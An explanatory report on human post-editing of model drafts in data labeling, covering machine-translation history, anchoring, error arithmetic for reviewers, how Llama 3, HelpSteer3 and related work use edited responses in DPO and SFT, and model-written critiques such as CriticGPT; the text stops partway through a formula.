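# Human post-editing of model drafts in data labeling

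## What is post-editing of model drafts?

Post-editing of model drafts is a method of producing training and evaluation data for language models. A model writes a draft, and a person corrects or approves it instead of starting from scratch. The draft can be a response to a user's request, a critique that lists a response's possible faults, or a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". Developers use the method to get data faster and make it more uniform. However, people tend to stay close to the draft, and a model's mistake that a person has approved looks the same as a human judgement in the finished dataset.

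### Four kinds of data from one prompt

A prompt is the text that a user gives a model. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open chat models, includes a prompt that asks for a poem to help the reader remember the first ten elements of the periodic table, with a line for each. An annotator, someone a developer or data vendor pays to produce data, can do four things with this prompt.

An annotator can write the answer herself, as one at Meta did with a rhyming poem that lists the elements from hydrogen to neon. Written answers are used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example responses. Meta gave the model the prompt and answer together but trained it only on the words of the answer, so a poem that put fluorine before oxygen would have taught it the wrong order.

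An annotator can rank two poems that models have written. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset, annotators pick one of six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or declare neither response valid. Three to five people judge each sample independently. This produces a preference pair, which is two responses to one prompt with one marked as better. Developers use such pairs to train a reward model, which learns from preferences to score responses. For a prompt x with chosen response y_c and rejected response y_r, Meta's basic training loss was −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where r is the score and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model, making the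 chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one.

She can edit the better poem, swapping two elements back into order and leaving the rest alone. The edited poem can serve as an SFT example, and it also implies a ranking, since it should be better than the version she started from. Meta collected edited responses like this for Llama 3. In *HelpSteer3* (2025), which drew on more than 7,000 annotators, three to five annotators write feedback on a response, and a separate pool edits the response based on that feedback.

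Or she can open the item and find that a model has already ticked "follows the instructions: yes". She confirms or changes this pre-filled label, often with one click.

Editing and approving are post-editing, but writing is not. Ranking is not post-editing either, even though models wrote both poems, because the annotator contributes a judgement that nobody has drafted for her. It would become post-editing if the screen also showed a suggested winner.

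### What the person may do with a draft

Annotators have the most options when the model drafts a response. They can accept the draft, edit it, reject it and write their own, or ask the model to revise it based on their comments. Asking for a revision is the hardest to classify, because the model writes the final wording while the annotator gives feedback and decides when to stop revising.

Model-drafted critiques are usually written to help with another task. In critique-assisted rating, a person rates a model's answer with the help of a model-written list of possible faults. OpenAI built CriticGPT, a model that criticizes code, for this kind of work. The rater can accept a point, reword it, delete it as false, or ask for another critique. Often only the rating goes into the dataset. In that case, a false point does harm only if it changes the rating, and a missed fault does harm only if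 the rater would have found it without the critique.

Drafted labels leave the least room for editing. If there are two possible labels, rejecting one means choosing the other, and there is nothing to revise unless the model also gives its reasons. Reviewers can sometimes accept a label without doing anything, which makes it hard to know afterwards whether anyone checked it. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016), a study of people correcting grammatical labels, dealt with this by putting a # sign beside every word. Reviewers had to remove the sign to approve the labels or write a correction after it.

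### From machine translation to language models

The term comes from translation. *Looking back to 1952* (Hutchins, 1997) traces the idea to early 1950, before anyone had programmed a computer to translate, when Erwin Reifler, a Chinese specialist at the University of Washington, proposed that humans edit text before and after a machine translated it. Researchers expected machines to translate word for word, so someone would have to pick the right equivalent for each word. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who held the first full-time post in the field, at MIT, thought an editor after the machine would be enough, and gave a paper called "MT with post-editor" at the first machine translation conference in June 1952.

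Bar-Hillel believed that the post-editor need not understand the source language. Hutchins considers this a mistake, because a good translation depends on checking the original for what its author meant. Yet Bar-Hillel himself feared that literal renderings of idioms would "make sense but the wrong sense", and that the post-editor would have no way of knowing. Hutchins adds that the danger proved smaller in practice than people had imagined. Bar-Hillel's warning is still the best early description of why fluent drafts are hard to correct, which is that their errors can't be seen by reading the draft alone.

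Post-editing continued after the early enthusiasm for automatic translation faded. The 1966 ALPAC report nearly ended American research on machine translation for more than a decade, and *Machine translation over fifty years* (Hutchins, 2001) describes how work then turned to systems that need human assistance. By 2017, post-editing was established enough for the international standards body ISO to publish requirements for full human post-editing of machine translation and for the competences of post-editors (ISO, 2017).

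Linguists adopted the same division of labor, which they called pre-annotation, to build collections of grammatically labeled text. In the Penn Treebank, a corpus of over 4.5 million words of American English, a program assigned each word its part of speech and people corrected the result. Marcus, Santorini and Magerman reported in *First Steps Towards An Annotated Database of American English* (1990) that correcting was faster, more consistent and more accurate than labeling by hand. A fuller account by Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz reported that four trained annotators took 20 minutes per 1,000 words to correct and 44 to label by hand, and that they disagreed with one another on 4.1% of words when correcting and 7.2% when labeling by hand. The experiment somewhat favored correcting, because every annotator did the manual texts first and had trained for fifteen hours on correcting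 but only six on manual labeling. The result still persuaded the field, and projects for German, French and Arabic also started from automatic output.

Language-model developers started using drafts later, because early models wrote too poorly for their output to be worth correcting. The Llama 2 paper describes when this changed at Meta. After collecting 27,540 examples for supervised fine-tuning, Meta's researchers compared 180 human-written answers with answers sampled from the model trained on those examples, and found the model's answers "often competitive" with the handwritten ones. They stopped collecting written answers and moved the effort to collecting preferences between model answers.

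The report concluded that "supervised data may no longer be the gold standard" for three reasons. First, annotators vary a great deal in how they write, and a model that imitates them also learns from their worst work. Second, a model trained by imitation can't write better than the most skilled annotators. Third, people can judge a text they could not have written, much as someone who cannot paint can still criticize a painting.

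This evidence was thin, since Meta manually read 180 examples and summarized the result in a phrase without giving a rate. Strictly, the argument favors ranking over editing, because an editor also has to write. But if the model's answer is about as good as the annotator's, there is little reason to make her start from nothing. She can spend her time on the parts that are wrong, though she may not find them.

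### Anchoring and over-reliance

Anchoring is the influence of a draft on a person's final answer, measured by comparison with people who did not see the draft. The comparison is needed because a person may agree with a draft simply because it is right. Berzak and colleagues tested this on 360 sentences by learners of English. For each sentence, one person wrote the grammatical analysis from scratch and another reviewed it, while two more people corrected the output of two different parsers, programs that analyze grammar automatically. Both parsers got about 82% of words fully correct when scored against the analysis written from scratch. When each was scored against the corrected version of its own output, they got 89% and 88%, because those reference answers had moved towards the parsers' output.

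Anchoring helps when the draft is right. Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023) started with the same concern, that annotators might "simply go along with" the draft. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, they found that annotators given drafts of Czech sentence annotations worked faster and more consistently, with no loss of quality.

Over-reliance is the harmful case, and definitions of it differ. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a behavior, distinct from trust, which is a state of mind. For example, an annotator who distrusts a model may still approve its label to save time. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice.

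Those definitions include cases where the draft did no damage, because someone who accepts a wrong label might have chosen the same label without it. The rest of this report uses a stricter definition, which is doing worse with the model's help than without it on items where the model is wrong. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed can separate errors caused by the advice from errors people would have made anyway, because they ask people for their own answer before showing the advice. With a pre-filled label there is no earlier answer to compare, so the only baseline is an unassisted control, meaning a comparable group of annotators or sample of items labeled without any draft.

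Agreement is a poor substitute for such a control. It is how often annotators give the same label, sometimes corrected for chance, and a shared draft can raise it without making anyone more accurate. The problem is worse when agreement is measured against the draft itself. For *HOLogicBench* (2026), a test of logical reasoning in language models, a person reviewed 64 model-assisted annotations with the originals in view and kept the same main verdict in 54 of them (84.4%). The paper reports this as agreement with the initial annotations, not as their accuracy.

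### The error left after review

Two rates describe what a reviewer does to a set of drafts. The catch rate is the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer corrects. The spoil rate is the share of correct drafts that the reviewer makes wrong. Write e for the error rate of the drafts, c for the catch rate and s for the spoil rate. Wrong drafts that slip through contribute e(1 − c) to the final error, and correct drafts that the reviewer ruins contribute (1 − e)s, so

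e_out = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s

In a hypothetical example, a model labels 1,000 items and gets 100 wrong, so e = 10%. The reviewer fixes 60% of the errors but makes 2% of the correct labels wrong. That leaves 40 of the original errors and adds 18 new ones (2% of 900), so the finished set has 58 errors, or 5.8%.

The spoil rate in this example is small, but it accounts for almost a third of the remaining errors, and that share grows as drafts improve. Review lowers the error rate only while ec is greater than (1 − e)s. For this reviewer, the two are equal at a draft error rate of about 3.2%. If the draft error rate were only 2%, the same reviewer, working just as carefully, would raise it to about 2.8%.

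The catch rate also doesn't measure over-reliance without a control group that labels the same items without drafts. If people without drafts would have got 50% of those 100 hard items right, a catch rate of 60% means the drafts did no harm there. If they would have got 75% right, the drafts lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points.

Many published experiments report only the error rate before and after review, which isn't enough to work out what share of errors the reviewers caught and what share of correct labels they spoiled. In the Penn Treebank experiment, the program's labels differed from the benchmark on 9.6% of words, and the corrected labels on 4.0% (or 5.4%, according to a later passage in the paper). If the 4.0% figure is right, the annotators might have caught 58% of the errors and spoiled nothing, or caught 68% and spoiled 1% of the correct labels. A manager would want to train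 annotators differently in each case.

Catch and spoil rates should be measured on the final answer, after any rewriting, rather than on the reviewer's verdict on the draft. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model answered, a reviewer model accepted or rejected the answer, and the first model revised what the reviewer had rejected. Models reviewing their own answers detected errors at the highest rate of any condition, yet accuracy did not rise significantly, partly because they also rejected 35% of the answers that were already correct. Self-review did little damage because the answering model left its answer unchanged after 15 of the 18 unjustified rejections, but the three answers it did change all became wrong. A reviewer from a different model family detected fewer errors but produced the only significant gain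 in accuracy, and 43% of its rejections led to a repair, compared with 15% under self-review. Although the reviewers in this experiment were models, the same way of measuring applies to human post-editing.

All of this assumes that an item has a right answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference data typically has no "true label", because annotators may legitimately prefer different things. In the poem about the elements, oxygen in the wrong place is an error that a reviewer catches or misses, but a weak rhyme is a matter of taste. For matters of taste, the closest equivalent to a catch rate is how often independent judges prefer the edited poem to the draft without knowing which is which.

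## How do edited responses become training data?

When Meta trained Llama 3, a family of open models released in 2024, it assumed that editing improves a response and ranked every edited response above the original. The ranking therefore reflects the editor's intent to improve the response, even if the edit failed to do so.

### Llama 3: rank first, then edit

At Meta, an annotator chats with models, and two of them answer at each turn. Meta uses models trained on different data and with different methods so that the answers vary. The annotator picks the better answer and rates it as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better than the other. Meta then asks her to improve the answer she picked, either by rewriting it herself or by telling the model what is wrong and having it revise the text. If she does either, the prompt has three responses, ranked from best to worst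 as edited, chosen and rejected, which form three pairs.

| Pair | Where the ranking comes from | Graded for strength? |
|---|---|---|
| chosen over rejected | The annotator compared two models' answers | Yes, on four levels |
| edited over chosen | The annotator set out to improve the chosen answer | No |
| edited over rejected | It follows from the other two rankings | No |

Meta trained its reward model on the whole ranking. It kept the pairwise loss from Llama 2 but dropped the margin term, which had stopped helping as the data grew. It put the prompt and all its responses into one training row, in shuffled order, instead of scoring each response separately. Meta calls this an approximation and found that it made training more efficient without reducing accuracy.

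Before training, Meta discarded samples in which the annotator had rated the chosen answer only slightly or marginally better than the rejected one. Read literally, this rule also discards any edits in those samples. If two models gave almost equally poor answers and the annotator edited one into a good answer, the sample would be dropped, even though the edit may be the most useful part of it.

Meta trained the reward model on preference data from every round so far, but used only the latest batches for DPO because they came from the strongest models yet and resembled what the model in training would write. Meta did not say whether DPO used edited responses or, if it did, whether they were paired with the chosen or the rejected answer. The pairing matters because an edit shares most of its text with the chosen answer and probably little with the rejected one.

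Edits seem to have affected SFT mostly indirectly, by influencing which model-written answers Meta kept. For each prompt, Meta sampled between 10 and 30 answers from its latest model, had the reward model select the best, and trained on that. Human-curated examples made up only a small part of the SFT data, so annotators' corrected sentences less often served as text to imitate.

Meta did not report what share of prompts had an edited response, saying only that "a portion" did. It also reported no comparison of reward models trained with and without edits, and it did not separate the edits that annotators typed from those that the model wrote at their request.

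### Which drafts do editors see?

Meta used editing differently when it trained Llama 3 to use tools such as a search engine or a Python interpreter. These dialogues often have several assistant messages per request, such as a search call followed by reasoning about the results. Annotators therefore judged individual messages. They picked the better of two candidates for each message and edited one only if both had major problems. The dialogue then continued from the chosen or edited message. Annotators could not rank or edit the tools' output.

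Correcting a faulty search call in a dialogue provides a training example and also keeps every later message from building on the error.

Meta also tried to reduce the number of edits and speed up annotation by first fine-tuning the model on synthetic tool-use dialogues from earlier Llama 3 checkpoints. As the model improved, Meta moved annotators from single-turn requests to longer dialogues and then to multi-step tasks. It also made ordinary prompts harder over time, to target areas where the model lagged. The error formula in the previous section gives another reason to use harder tasks. When a model already handles a task well, reviewers have few errors to correct and many correct answers that they could make worse.

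Baichuan, a Chinese developer, applies the tool-use editing principle to answers in general. Its three strongest models write five responses to each prompt. Software removes near-duplicates, and a judge model removes prompts on which all the responses score well or about the same. Annotators rank the remaining responses, score each for helpfulness, fluency and safety, and highlight any factual or logical errors. If every response scores low, the prompt goes to annotators who modify an answer until it meets the standard. Sometimes these editors also get a model-written critique. Baichuan says the critiques make the edits faster and better but gives no figures. In other cases, people list the typical defects in a sample of responses, and a model finds and rewrites those defects in the rest.

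These rules send different drafts to editors. Meta's annotators polish the stronger of two answers, so the edited version may differ from the chosen one by only a phrase. Baichuan's editors see prompts on which every model fell short, so their edits should be larger and closer to writing from scratch. For *HelpSteer3*, NVIDIA excluded from editing the responses that most annotators had found perfectly helpful, because there was nothing to improve, and those that most had found not helpful at all, because editors would have had to rewrite them completely.

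### What DPO learns from an edited pair

Two answers from two models may have hardly a sentence in common, while an edited answer and its draft share most of their words. The DPO loss treats such a pair in a particular way. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, derive it for a prompt x, a preferred response y_c and a rejected response y_r. With some rearranging it is

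L = −log σ(β[Δ(y_c) − Δ(y_r)]), where Δ(y) = log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before training, and β is a constant (Meta used 0.1). Δ(y) measures how much more probable a response has become since training started. The loss falls as Δ for the preferred response rises relative to Δ for the rejected one. At the start the two models are identical, so both Δ values are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69.

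A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Suppose the draft of the poem about the elements ends "nitrogen, fluorine, oxygen, neon" and the annotator corrects this to "nitrogen, oxygen, fluorine, neon". Everything up to "nitrogen" is the same text in the same context, so its terms are equal in both sums and cancel exactly at every step of training.

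The first changed word gives the clearest training signal because the loss compares the log probabilities of two words in the same context, log π(oxygen | … nitrogen) and log π(fluorine | … nitrogen). After that, the contexts differ. "Neon" appears in both poems, but it follows "fluorine" in one and "oxygen" in the other, so its two terms are not quite equal. The loss trains the model to make "neon" more probable after the right order and less probable after the wrong one, although "neon" is correct both times. When the two contexts are nearly alike, the model's predictions and the resulting training adjustments are too, so these terms almost cancel and most of the net adjustment comes from the changed words.

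SFT on the corrected poem gives unchanged tokens the same weight as corrected ones, because its loss is the negative sum of the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the response. Responses in Llama 3's preference data averaged 284 tokens. If an editor changed ten tokens in a response of that length, about 96% of the terms in the loss would train the model to repeat what a model had already written, including any habits of style that the editor left in.

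Because DPO concentrates on the words the editor changed, it can keep pushing their probabilities apart after the model has learned the correction. Suppose that after "nitrogen" the model first gives "oxygen" a probability of 0.3 and "fluorine" 0.4, and training moves them to 0.6 and 0.2. Ignoring the later words, Δ is 0.69 for the corrected poem and −0.69 for the draft. The model now prefers the right word three to one, but with β = 0.1 the loss has only fallen from 0.69 to 0.63, so training continues to widen the gap. With two unrelated answers, the separation needed to lower the loss would be spread over hundreds of words, but here it all has to come from one.

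Meta ran into a related problem with text shared by two responses. When the DPO loss included the formatting tokens at the start and end of messages, models sometimes repeated the ends of their answers or stopped abruptly. Meta hypothesized that the loss required the same tokens to become both more and less probable. It removed those tokens from the loss and added an SFT term on the chosen response with a weight of 0.2. Meta did not connect this problem to edited responses, but the two responses in an edited pair share almost all of their text.

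Some methods put extra weight on the corrections. *RLHF-V* (2023) does this for models that take images as well as text. People correct the hallucinations in a model's response, meaning statements that are not grounded in fact. The method then scores each response as a weighted sum of its segments, with corrected segments weighted more than unchanged ones by a factor γ greater than 1. Unchanged segments still count, so the model does not train on the edits alone. In the poem example, a larger γ gives more weight to the difference between "oxygen" and "fluorine" relative to the leftover difference over "neon". The dataset was small, with a size of 5.7K according to *A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2023).

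Berger and colleagues' 2023 method for translation is harsher. In each pass through the data, the model translates the training sentences again, and a program compares every translation with the human post-edit. Words that occur only in the model's version get a negative weight in the loss, so training lowers their probability directly.

### Imitation, preference training or both

Translation companies usually publish the post-edit and discard the machine's draft. Berger and colleagues argue that this wastes half of the information, since the draft shows what the editor thought was wrong. They also consider edits more trustworthy than rankings. Earlier research had found that people ranking two translations agreed less with one another than people rating translations on a five-point scale, because one translation may be more fluent and the other more faithful. A post-editor doesn't have to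 compare two finished texts, because she sets out to write a better version than the draft. Berger and colleagues say this makes the preference reliable "by construction".

They trained a multilingual language model, Tower-Base, on 7,000 English–German examples from Wikipedia and 9,290 English–Russian examples from Microsoft's software documentation. Each example had a source sentence, a machine translation and its post-edit. For preference training they used identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between Δ(y_c) and Δ(y_r) instead of rewarding ever larger gaps. They also tried adding an SFT term to the IPO loss, and tried both versions again after an initial round of SFT. The scores below come from XCOMET-XXL, an automatic metric of translation quality, used here without reference translations. Higher scores are better.

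| Source of the translations | English–German | English–Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Machine drafts in the dataset | 94.47 | 91.35 |
| Human post-edits of those drafts | 97.01 | 93.78 |
| Tower-Base before training | 94.75 | 65.07 |
| SFT on the post-edits | 97.01 | 93.55 |
| IPO | 97.18 | 72.90 |
| IPO with an SFT term | 97.51 | 93.73 |
| SFT, then IPO | 97.48 | 94.40 |
| SFT, then IPO with an SFT term | 97.57 | 94.76 |

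SFT alone brought the model roughly to the level of the human post-edits. IPO alone did well in German but poorly in Russian, because the untrained model often translated its instructions into Russian and ignored the source sentence. A preference loss only has to make one response more likely than another, so both can remain improbable. SFT followed by preference training scored highest in both languages, significantly above both SFT alone and the human post-edits. The second step added 0.6 points in German and 1.2 in Russian, so most of the benefit in Russian came from SFT.

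The second step helped because SFT had raised the probability of the machine drafts as well as the post-edits. The model had never seen the drafts in training, but they became more probable because they are so similar to the post-edits. In Russian the drafts gained more than the post-edits did. The untrained model gave the post-edit a higher probability than the draft in 59.5% of Russian test pairs and 57.8% of German ones. These figures were 57.2% and 61.7% after SFT, and 68.4% and 69.3% after both steps. Even then, the model gave the draft a higher probability in about three pairs out of ten.

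All these measurements are automatic, and no human translators compared the outputs. Berger and colleagues also used a smaller XCOMET model to decide when to stop training, which may favor the winning methods on metrics from the same family. But MetricX, a metric from a different group, gave broadly the same ranking. Word overlap with the reference translations fell under preference training, though the researchers saw no drop in quality.

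Editors left 56.7% of the Russian drafts unchanged, compared with 6.4% of the German ones. When a draft is unchanged, the chosen response y_c and the rejected response y_r are the same text, so the difference between their Δ values is always zero and the model learns nothing from the pair in preference training. SFT still uses the approved draft as a full training example, whether or not the editor checked it closely.

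### When the edit is worse than the draft

The post-edits in this dataset scored about 2.5 points higher than the drafts on XCOMET-XXL, on average, in each language. That average can still include many pairs in which the editor introduced an error. The hypothetical reviewer from the previous section repaired 60 of 1,000 items and ruined 18. If those items had been responses, 18 of the 78 edited pairs, or 23%, would mark the worse response as the better one. If only 20 of the 1,000 drafts were wrong, she would repair 12 and ruin about 20, so most of the pairs would be mislabeled. The unedited answers would not lower this error rate, because they produce no pairs.

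Annotators leave good answers alone more often than in this example, and many edits of correct answers change the wording without doing any damage. The example does show that an edited response is better "by construction" only to the extent that the editor is competent and careful. A reversed pair also does concentrated harm under DPO, because the training signal falls on the words the editor got wrong.

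*HelpSteer3* offers a partial test, because it kept failed edits. NVIDIA told its editors to apply feedback written by other annotators, but early in the project many instead made the changes they thought were needed. NVIDIA called these "bad edits" and had the tasks redone, which left a bad and a good edit for each of 3,274 responses to general and science questions. The set of finished edits covers 6,044 responses in the same categories. The bad edits shortened responses by 122 characters on average, while the good ones lengthened them by 33. According to NVIDIA, annotators who follow their own opinion tend to shorten responses because deleting is easier than writing.

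A "bad" edit here is one that ignored the feedback, though it may still have improved the response. NVIDIA paired each good edit with a bad edit or with the unedited response, but never compared the bad edit with the unedited response, so the data don't show how often an edit makes a response worse. They do show that editors with explicit instructions depart from them often enough to make rework necessary. A developer that ranks every edit first, as Meta did, relies on its quality checks to remove such cases.

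### Models that learn to edit

NVIDIA mainly wanted to train one model to give feedback on a response and another to apply it. The human feedback is two to ten sentences long and starts with one of a fixed set of verdicts, from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". Annotators write feedback on two responses to the same prompt and can revise both pieces of feedback before submitting, which discourages harsh verdicts on small faults. They may check facts online but may not use language models.

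For each response, NVIDIA kept only the three pieces of feedback whose verdicts agreed most, since its inspection suggested that outliers were usually mistaken. This makes the feedback more uniform but may discard feedback from the one annotator who noticed a real fault. Editors also had to summarize their changes. NVIDIA used Llama 3.3 70B to compare each summary with the feedback and dropped any feedback that the editor seemed to have ignored. The result was 81,642 responses with feedback and 14,461 with edits. Edits made code 782 characters longer on average, probably because editors added comments and handled unusual cases, while edits in other categories left the length about the same.

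NVIDIA's editing model showed a weakness of SFT on edited text. After SFT alone, it returned about 30% of responses unchanged, even when clear faults were identified in the feedback. NVIDIA attributed this to SFT counting every token. Human editors keep most of the original, so a model can reduce most of the loss by copying. NVIDIA then trained a reward model to prefer good edits over both bad edits and untouched responses, and used it in reinforcement learning to train the editing model toward edits that scored well. After this training, the model stopped returning responses unchanged.

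NVIDIA measured the gains on Arena Hard, an automatically scored benchmark of difficult user prompts. One round of feedback and editing raised Llama 3.3 70B from 62.4 to 74.8. NVIDIA's stronger variant of Llama 3.1 went from 85.0 to 87.0, though the confidence intervals overlapped. NVIDIA reached 92.7 by generating eight answers per prompt with sixteen pieces of feedback each and having another model select the best edit. This was slightly above DeepSeek R1's 92.3 in March 2025. An editing model trained without feedback did better on easy prompts but scored 84.5 on Arena Hard, lower than the unedited answers.

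In a small human check, three annotators per prompt compared the full system's answers with the original model's on 50 prompts, of which 44 gave usable results. The full system's answer was better in 16 cases, worse in 7 and about the same in 21. If the two were equally good, a split at least this lopsided would still occur about 9% of the time.

Developers can also use edits to train a reward model for writing quality. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) describes one that picks the best of several edits made by a language model. Experts ranked the results for fiction, nonfiction and marketing copy, with first drafts from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The edits picked by the reward model got the best average rank in all six combinations of genre and drafting model. Their advantage was clearer for fiction and for GPT-4o. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that the training data were mostly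 fiction and included nothing written by a Llama model. If so, a reward model learns the faults of particular drafting models, and a developer would need to collect new edits when the drafting model changes.

### Learning from users' edits

People who write with an AI assistant correct its drafts every day without having to be paid. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) studies how developers can use logs of these edits to fine-tune models. Each edited response is a text to imitate, and together with the original draft it forms a preference pair. The number of changes also serves as a measure of dissatisfaction, since a user who changes little was presumably content.

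They weaken the assumption that every edit improves the draft. A user may make a draft worse, but the better one version is relative to another, the more likely she is to edit towards it than away from it. Under this assumption, they prove that DPO can get arbitrarily close to the ideal model, given enough data that covers the relevant responses well. Their guarantee for SFT has an additional error term that depends on how often a user turns a draft into the ideal response in a single edit, and more data does not reduce it. For example, if someone fixes the greeting of an email but leaves its rambling middle, the edited version is better, so the preference is valid, but a model that imitates it learns to ramble.

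The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B to write summaries and emails, and another language model, Qwen 3 32B, to simulate a user with a hidden list of preferences, such as a professional greeting or bullet points. A thorough user applied the whole list, while a partial user applied only some of it each time. The measure was how much editing a thorough user still needed to do afterwards, as a fraction of the response's length, so lower scores are better.

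For summaries, SFT on a thorough user's edits reduced this from 0.95 to 0.54. SFT on a partial user's edits reduced it only from 0.94 to 0.93, much as the theory predicts. DPO did better than SFT with partial users, at 0.83, but with thorough users it got 1.08, which is worse than no training. Combining the two losses gave 0.21 and 0.36, the best results for summaries. In email writing, DPO beat SFT with both kinds of user. The combined loss matched DPO with thorough users but did worse with partial ones, at 0.49 against 0.34. Misra and colleagues suggest that the weight between the two losses may have been wrong there.

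To guard against a bad choice, they also kept all the trained models and used an algorithm that favored whichever had led to the least editing so far. This approach never outperformed every other method, but in its worst result it trailed the best method by 0.159, about the same as the combined loss did in its own worst result (0.161).

Misra and colleagues also saw the repetition that Meta had seen with shared formatting tokens. Their DPO and combined models tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, whatever settings the researchers tried, and the researchers cut off the repetitions before scoring. Meta, Berger and colleagues, and Misra and colleagues all combined imitation and preference training in some form. The evidence for combining them is decent, although it comes from automatic metrics and simulated users, which don't get tired or have unclear preferences as real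 users can.

Users can edit a draft using information that was missing from the model's input. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined 30,000 patient visits for which an AI product had drafted the clinical note and a clinician could edit it. The paper estimates that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that nothing in the model's input supported. For example, a doctor may add a laboratory result that she saw elsewhere. This improves the note, but a model trained to produce the edited note from the same input learns to make up plausible results.

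Because such real edits are private, Jeong and colleagues built an artificial set of edits from MIMIC-III, a public dataset of hospital records. Three small open models drafted summaries of 5,821 hospital stays. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the content and style of the clinician's original summary. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of these changes and found all of them reasonable.

Supervised fine-tuning on the raw edits moved the models' output closer to what clinicians write. For Gemma 3 4B, a score for overlap in clinical terms rose from 0.229 to 0.359. But accuracy relative to the patient's records, scored from 1 to 5, fell from 3.39 to 1.94 for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 2.92 to 1.95 for Llama 3.1 8B. Jeong and colleagues then used GPT-5.5 to check every change against the records and undo those the records didn't support. Training on the remaining edits kept much of the improvement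 with little or no loss of accuracy.

Nurse practitioners compared the summaries for ten patients. In eight cases, the untrained model stayed closer to the records than the model trained on raw edits. The model trained on filtered edits was as good as or better than the untrained one in nine cases. For Gemma's drafts, the filter agreed with clinicians about whether the records supported a change in 78% of the cases checked. Some of the unsupported changes may have been based on notes missing from the dataset.

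Paid annotators create the same problem when they look things up. NVIDIA encouraged its annotators to check facts online, and a fact found that way may be true but unknown to the model. Meta worked on the principle that post-training should teach a model to know what it knows, without adding knowledge. Switching from SFT to DPO would probably not help, because DPO concentrates its signal on changed text, which includes any added fact. A developer could catch some of these cases by having annotators mark any fact they look up while editing.

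## Do model-written critiques help raters find errors?

Model-written critiques should help raters notice errors that a fluent answer hides, and raters who see them do report more faults. It is much less clear whether these raters also judge answers more accurately. In two direct tests at OpenAI, critiques did not reliably help people pick the better of two answers.

### Planted flaws in summaries

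In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested whether model-written critiques help raters find errors in summaries. A labeler received a passage, a question about one aspect of it and a summary that answered the question. In one example, a model said a story was set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game. OpenAI fine-tuned one model to write both summaries and critiques, using examples from the same pool of labelers that later took part in the experiment.

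The labelers had to write as many different criticisms of a summary as they could. Those with assistance also saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by its estimate of how helpful each one was. They could copy a critique into their answer with one click and edit it. The summaries came from the model, from a person answering honestly, or from the same person deliberately hiding a flaw. Six labelers worked on each summarization question, one for each combination of source and assistance.

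Labelers assisted by model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws in about the same time. Most of the extra flaws were minor or concerned something the summary had left out, but labelers also found more major errors. They found a fault in 78% of the model's summaries with help, compared with 54% without, and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6.

Assisted labelers took most of their criticisms from the model-written list and edited only 15.3% of those they took. They took about as many as unassisted labelers found in total, and their own total was about 50% higher, so they must have written only about half as many criticisms themselves as unassisted labelers did. Some had probably noticed a flaw that was already on the list and selected it instead of writing it, but we can't tell from these numbers whether they also searched less.

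A longer list could also mean that labelers had accepted false criticisms. The researchers therefore asked the people who had written the misleading summaries to check whether labelers had found the hidden flaw and whether the labelers' other criticisms were valid. Labelers found the flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without, with standard errors of about five points each. The share of valid criticisms was about the same, at 71% with help and 73% without. This is the study's strongest evidence, because the writer of each summary knew in advance what was wrong with it.

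Even with model-written critiques, labelers missed more than half of the hidden flaws. They wrote more criticisms with this help, and so more invalid ones. The reported figures imply roughly 0.39 invalid criticisms per summary with help and 0.23 without. An invalid criticism does harm if it lowers the rating of a good answer.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

Two years later, OpenAI applied the idea to code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe training CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model, to quote passages from an answer and comment on each. In one example, ChatGPT had written a function that should only open files inside a folder called "/safedir", but its code checked only whether the file's path began with that name. CriticGPT pointed out that any folder whose name starts with "safedir" would also pass the check, which is a real security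 hole. It also objected that the function opened files only for reading, and the researchers note that it overstated the severity of the other problems it raised.

To train CriticGPT, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and explained each bug as if they had just caught it in a code review. They were supposed to check that a critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although OpenAI did not strictly enforce this. Each contractor then ranked four critiques of the code they had altered, three written by models and one made up of their own explanations. They also scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, such as whether it mentioned the inserted bug, missed a severe problem, or contained a nitpick or an invented problem.

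OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the contractors' overall rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that scored well.

The inserted bugs gave contractors a definite basis for judging critiques. When they compared two critiques of ordinary low-rated code without a known bug, they often disagreed about which was better. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in OpenAI's automated evaluations. These results complicate critique-assisted rating, because raters normally see unaltered answers and aren't told where the bugs are.

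The last step was a search over possible critiques. Longer critiques catch more bugs but also contain more false claims, and reinforcement learning alone had made the critic cautious. The search forces the critic to quote more passages and comment on them, draws 28 samples per answer, and keeps the critique with the highest value of

r + λn

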